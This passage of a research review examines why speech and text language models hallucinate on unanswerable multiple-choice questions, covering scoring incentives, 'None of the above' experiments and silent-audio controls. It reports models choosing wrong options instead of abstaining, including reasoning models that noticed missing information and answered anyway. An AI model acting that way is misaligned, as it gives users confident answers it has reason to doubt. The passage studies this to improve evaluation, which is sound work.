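Billa's method would give better evidence of inheritance. He compared end-to-end models with cascades built on the same base model and with a cascade built on a different one. He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when two systems always agree. On commonsense questions, Ultravox had a kappa of 0.65 with a cascade built on Qwen2.5 and 0.78 with one built on its own base, Llama 3.1, so the base model influenced which questions Ultravox got wrong. For Qwen2-Audio, switching to the supposedly matching base made little difference, and on a sentiment task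 it lowered kappa from 0.62 to 0.54. But Billa used only questions that had answers, so his results are about shared mistakes and don't show whether abstention carries over in the same way.

Wan and colleagues could make a similar check with the answers they already have. If hallucination in DeSTA2 and in the Llama 3 cascade were unrelated, both should hallucinate on about 5 of the same questions (7 × 12/17). If DeSTA2 inherited the tendency from Llama 3, the overlap should be larger, up to the maximum of 7. But an overlap of 7 would still occur by chance 4% of the time, so a firm conclusion would require a larger set.

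### An experiment that would isolate the cause

DeSTA2's design allows a cleaner experiment, because a researcher can remove only the adapter's 64 vectors, leaving a cascade in which Llama 3 reads a Whisper transcript. Running the system with and without the vectors, on the same transcripts and with the same prompt, would show how much hallucination the adapter adds. Hallucinations that persist without the vectors must come from Llama 3, the transcript or the prompt.

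A further run with corrected transcripts would separate recognition errors from the language model's own behaviour. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) compares end-to-end models with cascades of similar size at turning speech into structured commands, and also gives the models perfect transcripts to measure how well they do without recognition errors. For unanswerable questions, the corrected transcript would have to match the audio, because the faulty reference transcript contains the keyed answer and a model given that transcript would be right to choose it.

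These runs would show where DeSTA2's hallucinations arise, but not whether a different base model would have produced fewer. To test that, researchers would have to train the same kind of adapter on several base models, using target replies generated by each model itself, and check whether the end-to-end versions rank in the same order as the text models. The training takes fairly little compute, since Lu and colleagues needed only two graphics processors. Collecting enough unanswerable questions, probably several hundred, would be harder.

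### Questions that never reach the set

The search can miss a faulty question if models guess the answer in its key, because reviewers check a question only when many models choose a different answer. In the ferry example, a model that recognizes "six forty" but finds no such option may choose 6:14, which sounds similar. If most models do this, the question looks easy and nobody checks it.

For example, suppose transcript errors have produced 40 unanswerable questions and ten models answer each one. The keyed answer is a tempting guess for only half of the questions.

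| Keyed answer | Questions | Models choosing the key | Models choosing another wrong option | Models choosing (E) | Models that fail by the key | Reviewed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting | 20 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 of 10 | No |
| Not tempting | 20 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 8 of 10 | Yes |

Across all 40 questions, the models give 220 hallucinated answers out of 400, a rate of 55%. The reviewers see only the 20 questions in the second row, where the rate is 30%. They could judge all 20 correctly and still underestimate hallucination by nearly half, because the questions that models hallucinate on most often are missing.

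The two questions about Nexi's earnings call may be real examples. The company's own account of the call suggests that their answer keys are wrong, and if so, both belong in the unanswerable set. But DeSTA2 chose the answer marked correct on both, and if most other models did the same, neither question came up for review.

The bias may differ between models. Five of the 13 systems in the main comparison are cascades that use the same language model, Qwen2-7B, to answer. Suppose that a question was flagged for review if at least seven of the 13 systems failed it, that the five cascades always gave the same answer, and that each of the other eight systems failed an unanswerable question half the time, independently of the rest. If Qwen2-7B chose (E), the question would already have five failures and need only two more, so it would be flagged 96.5% of the time. If Qwen2-7B guessed the keyed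 answer, at least seven of the other eight systems would have to fail, so the question would be flagged only 3.5% of the time.

Real answers are less uniform than this, but the selection still mostly removes questions on which Qwen2-7B guessed the key and keeps those on which it abstained. This bias may be one reason why the Qwen cascade hallucinated on only 2 of the 17 questions, assuming that it used Qwen2-7B or a closely related model. The Llama 3 cascade was not among the 13 systems, so its guesses did not remove any questions, and comparing it with Qwen is somewhat unfair to it. But the Vicuna cascade was not among them either and had the lowest hallucination count of all, so the bias can't explain the whole difference between Llama 3 and the others.

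It is unknown how many of the questions that most models answered "correctly" are also faulty. Estimating the number would require listening to a random sample of them. Even if all 200 questions in such a sample were sound, up to 1.5% of the rest could still be faulty (at 95% confidence), or about 36 questions, which is twice as many as the unanswerable set contains.

### No matching questions with answers

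The set contains no answerable questions, so a model that always chose (E) would score perfectly. Nesterenko and colleagues included both answerable and unanswerable questions when they compared Qwen2-Audio with a cascade. They said they knew of no earlier work comparing the two architectures on abstention, although the six counts from Wan and colleagues are a small comparison of that kind.

The ordinary test partly makes up for the missing questions. (E) is never the correct answer there, so every abstention lowers a model's accuracy. A model with 90% accuracy can have over-refused at most 10% of the questions, and fewer if some of its errors were wrong choices among the other options. If a model abstains at random, its hallucination rate and over-refusal rate add up to 100%. The last column below adds each system's hallucination rate to the highest over-refusal rate its accuracy allows.

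| System | Accuracy on the ordinary test | Highest possible over-refusal rate | Sum with hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen cascade | 91.7% | 8.3% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 83.9% | 16.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 cascade | 95.7% | 4.3% | 45.5% |
| DeSTA2 | 83.9% | 16.1% | 86.7% |
| Vicuna cascade | 87.3% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| SALMONN | 60.3% | 39.7% | 63.2% |

All the sums are below 100%, and the cascades' are far below. The Vicuna cascade chose (E) on 16 of the 17 unanswerable questions but on at most 12.7% of the ordinary ones, so its low hallucination count does not come from always abstaining. SALMONN is harder to judge because it failed almost 40% of the ordinary questions. If many of those failures were abstentions, its low count of 4 hallucinations partly reflects a general tendency to choose (E), as well as any ability to notice missing information. DeSTA2's sum is the closest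 to chance, and it would exceed 100% if the model's true hallucination rate were near the top of the interval.

Wan and colleagues say that Llama 3 did better than expected on the ordinary test because it hallucinates. A model that guesses will get some questions right that a more cautious model would leave unanswered. But the Llama 3 cascade scored 4.0 percentage points higher than the Qwen cascade, which failed only 8.3% of the questions. Even if all of those failures were abstentions and Llama 3 guessed on every one, it would have to guess correctly 48% of the time to gain 4.0 points, compared with 25% for random picks among four options. Unless Llama 3 guessed that well, perhaps by choosing the option that looked most like a garbled word in the transcript, at least part of its lead comes from better reading.

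Accuracy on the ordinary test is still an imperfect substitute for accuracy on matching answerable questions. Transcript errors tend to occur where speech is unclear or a name is unfamiliar, so the recordings behind the 17 questions are probably harder than average. A model may choose (E) because it couldn't make out the speech, without noticing that the right option was missing. It would then also choose (E) on answerable questions about the same recordings, but there are too few of these to change its overall accuracy much.

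Better controls already exist, because GPT-4o wrote three questions about every recording. If the 17 unanswerable questions come from 17 different recordings, those recordings have 34 other questions, which every model has already answered. Wan and colleagues could check those 34 against the audio and count how often each model chose (E) on the answerable ones.

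## Why models guess: scoring theory and text-only experiments

The Llama 3 cascade answered 7 of the 17 unanswerable questions although its language model received only text, so guessing doesn't depend on audio input. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that guessing persists because most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains. In experiments with written questions, models often choose a wrong option when the right one is missing, even when instructed to abstain, but these experiments don't show that scoring is the cause.

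### Guessing under right-or-wrong scoring

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for an error or an abstention. An answer with probability p of being correct earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so answering is better whenever there is any chance of being right. In the ferry example, a random pick among the four piers earns a quarter of a point on average.

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes, provided that some answer would earn the point and no abstention would. An unanswerable question may have no answer that earns the point, but guessing on it still loses no points. A test-taker that can't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones should therefore answer them all.

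Developers choose models and training methods partly by scores of this kind. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading guide may rank "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column below adds the score per 100 questions if one point were deducted for each error.

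| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score with a one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | -56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | -4.8 |

o4-mini ranks first on accuracy alone, despite making more than three times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. With the penalty for errors, GPT-5-mini scores far higher than o4-mini, but a program that never answered would score higher than both.

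### The penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

Let an error cost L points. An answer with probability p of being correct now earns, on average,

p − (1 − p)L

Abstaining still earns zero, so answering pays only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make the break-even point equal a chosen confidence t, set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

For a confidence threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2, which the 2026 version corrects.) If an assistant is 80% sure that the ferry leaves at 6:40, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. If it is 60% sure, answering loses 0.6 points on average, so it should abstain.

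Examiners have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust. In their SimpleQA experiment, they told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers earned credit and that it should make its best guess. It then left only 1.5% of questions unanswered, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction. Evidently, GPT-5-mini had previously left unanswered some questions that it could have answered correctly.

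Stated penalties were less effective at getting models to abstain. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. The models generally abstained more as the stated confidence threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative average scores, so they would have done better by always abstaining. Either they were too confident in their answers or they didn't act on their doubts.

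### Errors that begin in pretraining, and objections

Scoring explains why guessing might survive, but not where it comes from. Kalai and colleagues trace its origin to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Their argument uses the model as a judge of statements, which accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Half of the statements are valid and half are plausible errors picked at random. They prove that

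rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements − r − d

Here r is the ratio of valid answers to erroneous ones, which is small when a question has many plausible wrong answers. The term d measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of its training text, and pretraining tends to reduce this mismatch.

If a fact follows no pattern, as with a stranger's birthday, the judge can't separate true statements from false ones, and the model will generate false ones. In a simplified setting, the error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of birthdays appear once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Similarly, if a pier number is missing from a recording, nothing determines the answer, but a model trained to continue text still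 gives some probability to every plausible pier.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives scoring a smaller role than this account does, arguing that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination, which scoring then amplifies. But Kalai and colleagues argue that a program with a set of stored answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else. This shows that hallucination is avoidable in principle, though such a program can answer very little. They also cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to cover some valid ones. A broadly useful model may therefore be unable to avoid errors entirely.

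OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, argues that greater accuracy will not eliminate hallucination, because some questions have no available answer, however capable the model. This argument is especially strong for recordings, because better recognition cannot recover a pier number that nobody spoke.

The causal claim is the weakest part of the argument. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both inability and incentive as causes but do not separate them experimentally. The SimpleQA results show that an instruction can change how often a finished model abstains, but they don't show that benchmark scores led its developers to train it to guess. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use.

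### When "None of the above" is worth choosing

When a test adds (E), "None of the above", only to questions that already contain the right answer, a model that maximizes its score should never choose it, however little it heard. Penalizing errors doesn't change this unless the test counts (E) as an abstention, because (E) otherwise receives the same penalty as any other wrong option.

The best choice changes if (E) is sometimes correct. Let q be the share of questions on which it is the keyed answer. Let a be the probability of the evidence that the model has when (E) is correct, and b the probability of the same evidence when one of the other four options is correct. By Bayes' rule,

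probability that (E) is correct = qa / [qa + (1 − q)b]

The other four options share the remaining probability, 1 − q. If the most likely of them has a fraction m of it, a model that maximizes its score should choose (E) when qa is greater than (1 − q)bm.

With no evidence, a equals b and each listed option has a quarter of the remaining probability, so (E) is the best choice only if it is correct on more than one question in five.

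Now suppose the assistant hears "six forty" but the listed times are 6:14, 6:04, 6:24 and 5:14. Either the right time is missing or the assistant misheard. Suppose also that it hears an unlisted time on 90% of questions where (E) is correct and, because it mishears, on 10% of the others. If it misheard, 6:14 is the most likely answer, with a 60% chance of being right.

| Share of questions with (E) correct | No evidence: (E) | No evidence: each listed option | Heard "six forty": (E) | Heard "six forty": 6:14 |
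|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 60% |
| 1% | 1% | 24.8% | 8.3% | 55% |
| 5% | 5% | 23.8% | 32.1% | 40.7% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 69.2% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 90% | 6% |

The break-even share in the "six forty" case is 6.25%. Below that, a model trying to maximize its score should choose 6:14 even though it heard something else. In the test by Wan and colleagues, which never marks (E) as correct, the confirmed unanswerable questions make up only 0.7% of the total. A model that maximized its score would guess on them, while one that followed the instruction to choose (E) when information was missing would not. A hallucination rate from such a test therefore partly measures whether a model maximizes its score or follows the instruction.

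A model isn't told the share in advance, but its training may have led it to expect a particular one. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* found that only 352 of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions on 57 subjects, offer "None of the above" as an option. If training data resemble MMLU, models have seen few examples where it is the right choice.

The same researchers found that training can change this. They trained a small Llama 3 model on ordinary questions and on versions in which "None of the above" replaced either the right option or a wrong one. Before filtering, "None of the above" was correct in half of the questions that offered it. The table gives the model's accuracy on MMLU after training on ordinary questions only, on correct answers to all three versions, and on pairs of correct and incorrect answers (preference training).

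| Test questions | Ordinary questions only | Correct answers | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.2% | 62.5% | 63.6% |
| "None of the above" is correct | 28.5% | 49.5% | 57.7% |
| "None of the above" is wrong | 64.1% | 55.0% | 54.7% |

The trained models chose the option more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, as a higher expected share would predict. But the gains were larger than the losses, so the models also became somewhat better at telling the two cases apart.

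### Experiments that remove the right option

A model may choose a wrong option because it doesn't know the answer. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried to rule this out by keeping only the questions that a model answered correctly under every order of the options. They then replaced the right option with "None of the above". The table shows how often seven models, most of them now outdated, chose that replacement on questions from MMLU.

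| Model | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 18.3% | 19.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 17.2% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.6% | 31.3% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 24.7% | 40.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.6% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 68.6% |

Without examples, five of the seven models did worse than random guessing among four options. "None of the above" was the right answer in the examples, so the models could also infer from them that it was a common answer. With the examples, six models chose it more often, though Llama 3 8B barely changed, and Llama 2 13B chose it less often.

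Wang and colleagues suggest that models compare the options and choose the least incorrect one without checking whether it is correct. When the researchers presented each wrong option separately and asked whether it was right, GPT-4o rejected only 73.0% of them and Llama 3 70B only 41.7%. Their explanation competes with the scoring one, because a model that accepts a wrong option as true isn't guessing to gain a point, and a penalty for errors may do little to prevent the error.

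*None of the Above, Less of the Right* extended the test to 28 models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. When "None of the above" replaced the right option, accuracy fell from 90.8% to 65.7% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 90.1% to 60.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. When it replaced a wrong option, scores stayed close to the originals, so the phrase itself did not cause the drop. The drop was smaller in mathematics, probably because a model can work out the answer and then find it missing from the options. A small Llama model chose the correct option 32.3% of the time when that option was worded "None of the above" but 13.4% when it was worded "Answer not found".

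People have similar trouble. The researchers cite an earlier study in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "None of the above" was the right answer.

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten frontier models rewrite multiple-choice questions so that a new option, "None of the above", was the only correct answer. Each model then answered its own questions in a separate call. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71, Claude Opus 4.5 0.31, GPT-5.1 0.20 and GPT-5.2 0.13. The standard errors are about 0.15 to 0.21, so the two GPT scores are compatible with chance. Low scores may also partly reflect faulty rewriting, because a model that left a correct option in the list by mistake would be marked inconsistent for choosing it.

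More recent results are better, at least in mathematics. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions. They told the models to abstain if no listed option was valid and explained the scoring: four points for a correct answer, zero for an abstention and minus one for an invalid choice. The last column below counts only questions that the model had answered correctly in every original run.

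| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Wrong option chosen after removal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94.1% | 15.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.5% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 8.6% |

Qwen3-8B looks best, but only 76.9% of its responses were usable, so its figure may be too favourable. Accuracy on the original questions is a poor guide to the error rate after the correct option is removed. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash had almost the same original accuracy, but Claude chose a wrong option about twice as often as Gemini after the removal.

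Changing the penalty from half a point to two points made almost no difference. Kim and Jung take this to mean that the behaviour doesn't depend on the stated penalty, but they tested only a narrow range. Because a correct answer earned four points, the break-even confidence rose only from 11% to 33%, below the thresholds of 50% to 90% that Kalai and colleagues used. Mentioning that all the options might be invalid had a larger effect. When the prompt stated the penalty but left this out, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 31.2% of the time instead of 9.1%. In terms of Bayes' rule, the fuller instruction gives questions with no valid option a nonzero prior probability.

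The error rates were much higher outside mathematics. On 340 MMLU questions from several subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option for 42.2% of the questions it had reliably solved, compared with 12.8% in mathematics.

Reading comprehension is closer to spoken question answering, because the answer should come from a supplied passage. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) includes a small test on RACE, a set of English reading exams, with the right answer removed from about half of the questions. With "none" as an option, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a false-answer rate of 9.5% and a false-abstention rate of 10.5%. If the first rate is a share of the questions with no right answer and the second a share of the questions with one, they add up to 20%, far below the 100% expected of a model that abstains at random. When several questions shared one pool of answers, false answers rose to 21.1% and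 false abstentions fell to 3.2%, so the format can shift the balance between the two errors.

How often models choose "None of the above" also depends on the quality of the wrong options. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), models chose it for 93% to 100% of lists made of random wrong options. They chose it for 79% to 88% of lists with the original wrong options from HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, but for only 7% to 37% of lists from European Court of Human Rights cases. A speech test whose wrong options sound like the right one is probably closer to the harder lists. Models also tend to avoid "None of the above" in video tasks. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) found that six models gave it very little probability after the right answer to a question about a video had been removed.

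### Noticing that information is missing and answering anyway

A wrong choice doesn't show whether the model overlooked the problem or noticed it and answered anyway. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which makes it possible to tell these cases apart. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on written questions that lacked necessary information, including mathematics problems with a missing premise and medical cases. Another language model judged whether the reasoning mentioned the missing information, and people checked a sample of its judgments.

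| Model | Gap not noticed | Noticed, but answered | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 54.7% | 26.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47.1% | 31.8% | 21.1% |

The table is based on the assumption that a model had detected the missing information whenever it abstained. This was true of all 200 abstentions that the researchers checked by hand. Each model answered about 60% of the questions in which it had detected missing information.

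A model that maximized its score under right-or-wrong scoring would do the same, because a guess can still earn points after the model notices that information is missing. But the result doesn't prove that scoring is the cause, since training mainly on solvable problems could also teach a model to finish with an answer.

Instructing the models to check for missing information before answering closed most of the gap. Qwen3 then noticed missing information in 72.8% of cases and abstained in 65.8%. Gu and colleagues also trained the models to state whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it. After this training, the DeepSeek model abstained on 88.5% of the questions with missing information, but its accuracy on complete questions fell from 91.8% to 86.8%. In most of the remaining failures, the model never noticed that information was missing, so a rule about when to abstain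 can't fix them.

Altered options, such as "(B) Net" for "(B) Nexi", may reflect a similar gap, since the letter in the answer belongs to an option with different wording. These answers contain too little reasoning to show whether the model detected the mismatch.

### What carries over to speech

These experiments show that language models guess even when questions are given as text, sometimes on questions they can otherwise answer correctly. A speech model built on such a text model could therefore hallucinate even if it recognized every word correctly. The experiments can't tell us how often it would, because rates differ widely even between text tests. GPT-5-mini's error rate was more than three times as high on mixed subjects as on mathematics.

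The Llama 3 results show that applying text-only error rates directly to spoken questions would be misleading. Wang and colleagues found that the 8B model failed to choose "None of the above" on 81.7% of the altered MMLU questions. The Llama 3 cascade failed less often on the 17 unanswerable speech questions, where even the upper end of the interval was 64%. This is perhaps because Wan and colleagues told the model when to choose (E) and gave it a transcript, whereas it had to answer the MMLU questions from memory.

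Audio could raise or lower the rate of guessing. If a model reads a clear passage and finds no matching option, the right option is most likely missing, but if it listens to a noisy recording, it may have misheard. In the "six forty" example, raising the chance of hearing an unlisted time by mistake from 10% to 40% raises the break-even share for (E) from about 6% to 21%, so guessing becomes the better strategy on many more tests. But if the model is told to choose (E) when the speech is unclear, the same noise could lead it to abstain more often.

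A test proposed for DeSTA2 would run the speech model on recordings and its base language model on corrected transcripts. This would measure the effect of audio if some questions included the right option and others left it out.

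## Control experiments: silent recordings and reordered options

A correct answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't show that the model used the recording. In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite a question about the source of "the moo sound" from MMAU, a widely used audio test. A model can answer "cow" without listening. Researchers can detect such answers by removing the recording, or by keeping it and changing the order or wording of the options.

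### Replacing the recording with silence

In a silent-audio control, researchers keep the question and options but replace the recording with silence. If the questions require listening, accuracy should fall to chance, which is 25% with four options. A higher score usually means the model can answer some questions from the wording or its general knowledge.

He, Du and colleagues (2025; ICLR 2026) ran this control in *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness* on AudioMCQ, their set of 571,118 four-option questions. A text model had written the questions from descriptions of recordings, with instructions to make them answerable only by listening. The researchers replaced each recording with 30 seconds of silence and gave the questions to three audio models, Audio Flamingo 2, R1-AQA and Kimi-Audio. For 54.8% of the questions, at least two of the three models chose the answer marked correct, and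 the researchers classed these questions as having a weak audio contribution.

Luck accounts for part of that figure. Three models picking independently at random would produce at least two correct answers on 15.6% of four-option questions, and on 25% if they always agreed. If the text either reveals the answer to a question or doesn't help at all, about 40% to 46% of AudioMCQ is answerable without audio. The share that met the criterion varied by source, from 26.7% for questions about the timing of sounds to 45.6% for the main speech collection and 75.5% for a collection focused on reasoning.

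Foo and colleagues tested eight models on three existing benchmarks without the audio. They report that the models kept 60% to 72% of their accuracy, but this overstates the problem, because random guessing alone would achieve a good part of that accuracy. The last column below counts only accuracy above chance. For MMAR, chance is 29.3%, since 17.1% of its questions have only two options.

| Benchmark | With audio | Without audio | Chance | Above-chance accuracy kept |
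|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 25.5% | 44% |
| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 29.3% | 18% |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0% | 36.0% | 25.9% | 42% |

Speech questions depended more on the audio than music questions did. On MMAU, accuracy fell from 67.2% to 39.5% for speech and from 65.9% to 47.1% for music. The accuracy of DeSTA2.5, a later model in the same series as DeSTA2, fell from 65.2% to 28.1% on MMAU. This makes it less likely that DeSTA2's high accuracy came from clues in the questions, although the two models answered different tests.

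Newer models may need the evidence even less. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* reports a text version of the control, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly answered 96.3% of a set of RACE reading questions with the passage and 67.4% without it.

Silence can change a model's answers. *When Silence Matters* (Li, Lin and Lee, 2025) added five seconds of silence to written problems that needed no audio. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B solved 79.15% of the arithmetic problems with or without the silence, but 10.2% of its answers changed between right and wrong. Longer silences had larger effects. Leaving out the audio avoids this problem, but the result can then depend on whether the prompt mentions that the audio is missing. In *BEANS-Next and ROOTS* (2026), a set of tests on animal sounds, two text models that weren't told the audio was missing answered "Yes" to all 2,000 questions about whether a bird was present.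 They scored 50%, the level expected by chance, even though they had no audio to base their answers on. A fall to chance therefore shows that the model can't work out the answers from the text, but it doesn't show that the model has stopped guessing.

### Filtering out questions that the text gives away

The 2026 edition of DCASE, an annual challenge in machine listening, included a task on questions that require the audio. The organizers call reliance on text "textual hallucination", even when the answer is correct. According to *Summary of DCASE 2026 Task 5* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026), they discarded a question if more than one audio model answered it correctly when silence replaced the recording, if the right option was the most predictable to a model without the audio, or if a text model could answer it from general knowledge. People then checked the remaining answers against the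 recordings.

The best of the 36 entries answered 58.33% of the 3,000 final questions correctly, compared with 53.17% for an unmodified Qwen3-Omni. All the entries missed the same 233 questions. The organizers attribute this to shared weaknesses in the models, but some of the answer keys may also be wrong.

One entrant, Nam (2026), in *Learning from Audio-Dependency Errors*, measured how well Qwen3-Omni did when the recording was missing or belonged to another question.

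| Input | Development questions | Sample of training questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recording | 65.90% | 89.33% |
| No recording | 30.93% | 57.21% |
| Recording from a random other question | 29.25% | 45.70% |

The filter removed most of the clues from the 1,607 development questions, but accuracy without a recording was still too far above 25% to be luck. Qwen3-Omni answered 1,059 of these questions correctly with the recording. It answered 402 of those 1,059 correctly without the recording, while random guessing would have produced about 265 correct answers.

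How well a filter removes questions that can be answered without audio depends on the models used to build it. The training questions come from the part of AudioMCQ that He and colleagues classed as having a strong audio contribution, because at most one of their three models had answered each question correctly when given silence. Qwen3-Omni, a newer model, still answered more than half of Nam's sample correctly without a recording.

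Training on multiple-choice questions can also improve guessing. In *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after such training. A model trained on AudioMCQ gained 5.0 percentage points on MMAU with the real recordings and 6.4 with silence. After one kind of training, Qwen2-Audio gained 14.8 points with recordings, and it still gained 7.6 points when every training recording was silent. Some of the improvement came from following the format, as the share of Qwen2-Audio's answers that matched no listed option fell from 17.2% to 7.6% after training with real audio. Those answers may have included altered options, but Chen and colleagues don't count them separately.

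### Changing the order and wording of the options

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing the Order*, tested six audio-language models on MMAU, MMAR and MMLU, both in their original form and with the questions and options read aloud by a synthetic voice. They moved the correct answer to each of the four positions in turn and shuffled the other options. Phi-4-Multimodal's accuracy varied by up to nearly 24 percentage points, while that of Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Qwen2.5-Omni models varied by about 5.

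The preferred position differed between models. Phi-4-Multimodal often favoured A and avoided D, while Gemini generally preferred D. Voxtral-Mini avoided D when the options were written but preferred it when they were spoken, so a text-only test can't establish a model's preference in speech. The larger Voxtral model had preferences similar to those of its base language model, but Qwen2.5-Omni-7B did not. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether speech models inherit these preferences.

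The position of the correct answer also affects the silent-audio control. In the 933 MMAU questions that Lin and colleagues used, the correct answer was D 12.6% of the time and A 38.3% of the time, which is the score a model would get by always choosing A. When He and colleagues tested Qwen2-Audio on MMAU with silent audio, it scored 38.8%, so that result alone is not evidence that it knew any of the answers.

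López and colleagues tested four models on MMAU, MMAR and the speech benchmark MMSU, using all 24 orders of four options. Kimi-Audio's accuracy on MMAU ranged from 58.9% to 71.1%, and was highest with the published order. This could be because A is the correct answer more often than the other letters in that order, or because Kimi-Audio had seen the published questions in training.

A model's accuracy can stay stable when the options are reordered, even if many of its answers change. Across the 24 orders, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on MMSU stayed between 62.0% and 63.4%, but any two orders produced the same answer only 63% of the time. A model that knew half the answers and guessed the rest at random would have almost the same results, with 62.5% accuracy (50% + 50%/4) and 62.5% agreement. Other explanations are possible, such as weak preferences that a new order can overturn, but accuracy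 alone doesn't reveal guessing or weak preferences.

Rewording had larger effects than reordering. Audio Flamingo 2 answered 45.5% of MMAR questions correctly in their original form. Its accuracy rose as high as 72.6% when López and colleagues reworded only the correct option, and fell as low as 16.0%, well below chance, when they reworded only the wrong ones. Reworded options were longer on average, and the researchers suggest that models tend to choose long options. That tendency seems too weak to explain the full change in accuracy, because the four models chose the longest option between 42.5% and 52.4% of the time, and that option was correct 45.1% of the time.

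### "None of the above" in last place

Many hallucination tests put "None of the above" last, as Wan and colleagues did. A model that picks the last option whenever it is unsure will then seem very good at abstaining, and one that avoids the last option will seem to hallucinate constantly, even if both are equally able to recognize that information is missing. The preferences that Lin and colleagues found make both cases plausible, although a model may treat a fifth option differently from a fourth.

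Reordering the options can have a small average effect on abstention and still change many individual answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested a text model on questions about social bias, with "unknown" as one of three options. The model abstained 92.58% of the time when "unknown" came first and about 95% of the time when it came second or third. But for 7.8% of the questions, changing only the order switched the model between answering and abstaining. Position is also unlikely to explain why models abstain so rarely in some tests. *When No Answer Is Correct* tried "None of the above" in every position, and video models still mostly chose a wrong option.

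A model may also choose an extra option simply because it is there. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding "Unknown" to true-or-false questions led text models to choose it 34.5% of the time and lowered their accuracy by 19.8 percentage points. Adding random unrelated words instead of "Unknown" had a similar effect. On questions with four lettered options, adding "Unknown" changed little, so the problem may be less serious in the usual format.

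### A design that separates listening from guessing

A better test would ask each question in three versions. In the ferry example, the first version pairs the announcement with piers one, two, three and four as the options. The second keeps the announcement but replaces pier four with pier six. The third uses the original options with a silent recording. All three include a fifth option, "The recording does not support any of these answers", which is correct in the second and third versions and avoids the ambiguity of "None of the above".

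Each version would run five times, with the options rotated so that each one appears once in every position. This takes 15 runs per question, compared with 360 if all 120 orders of the five options were used. The table shows how four kinds of model would respond.

| Model | Pier four listed | Pier four missing | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listens and abstains when unsure | Pier four | Abstains | Abstains |
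| Guesses from the text | Most plausible pier | Most plausible pier | Most plausible pier |
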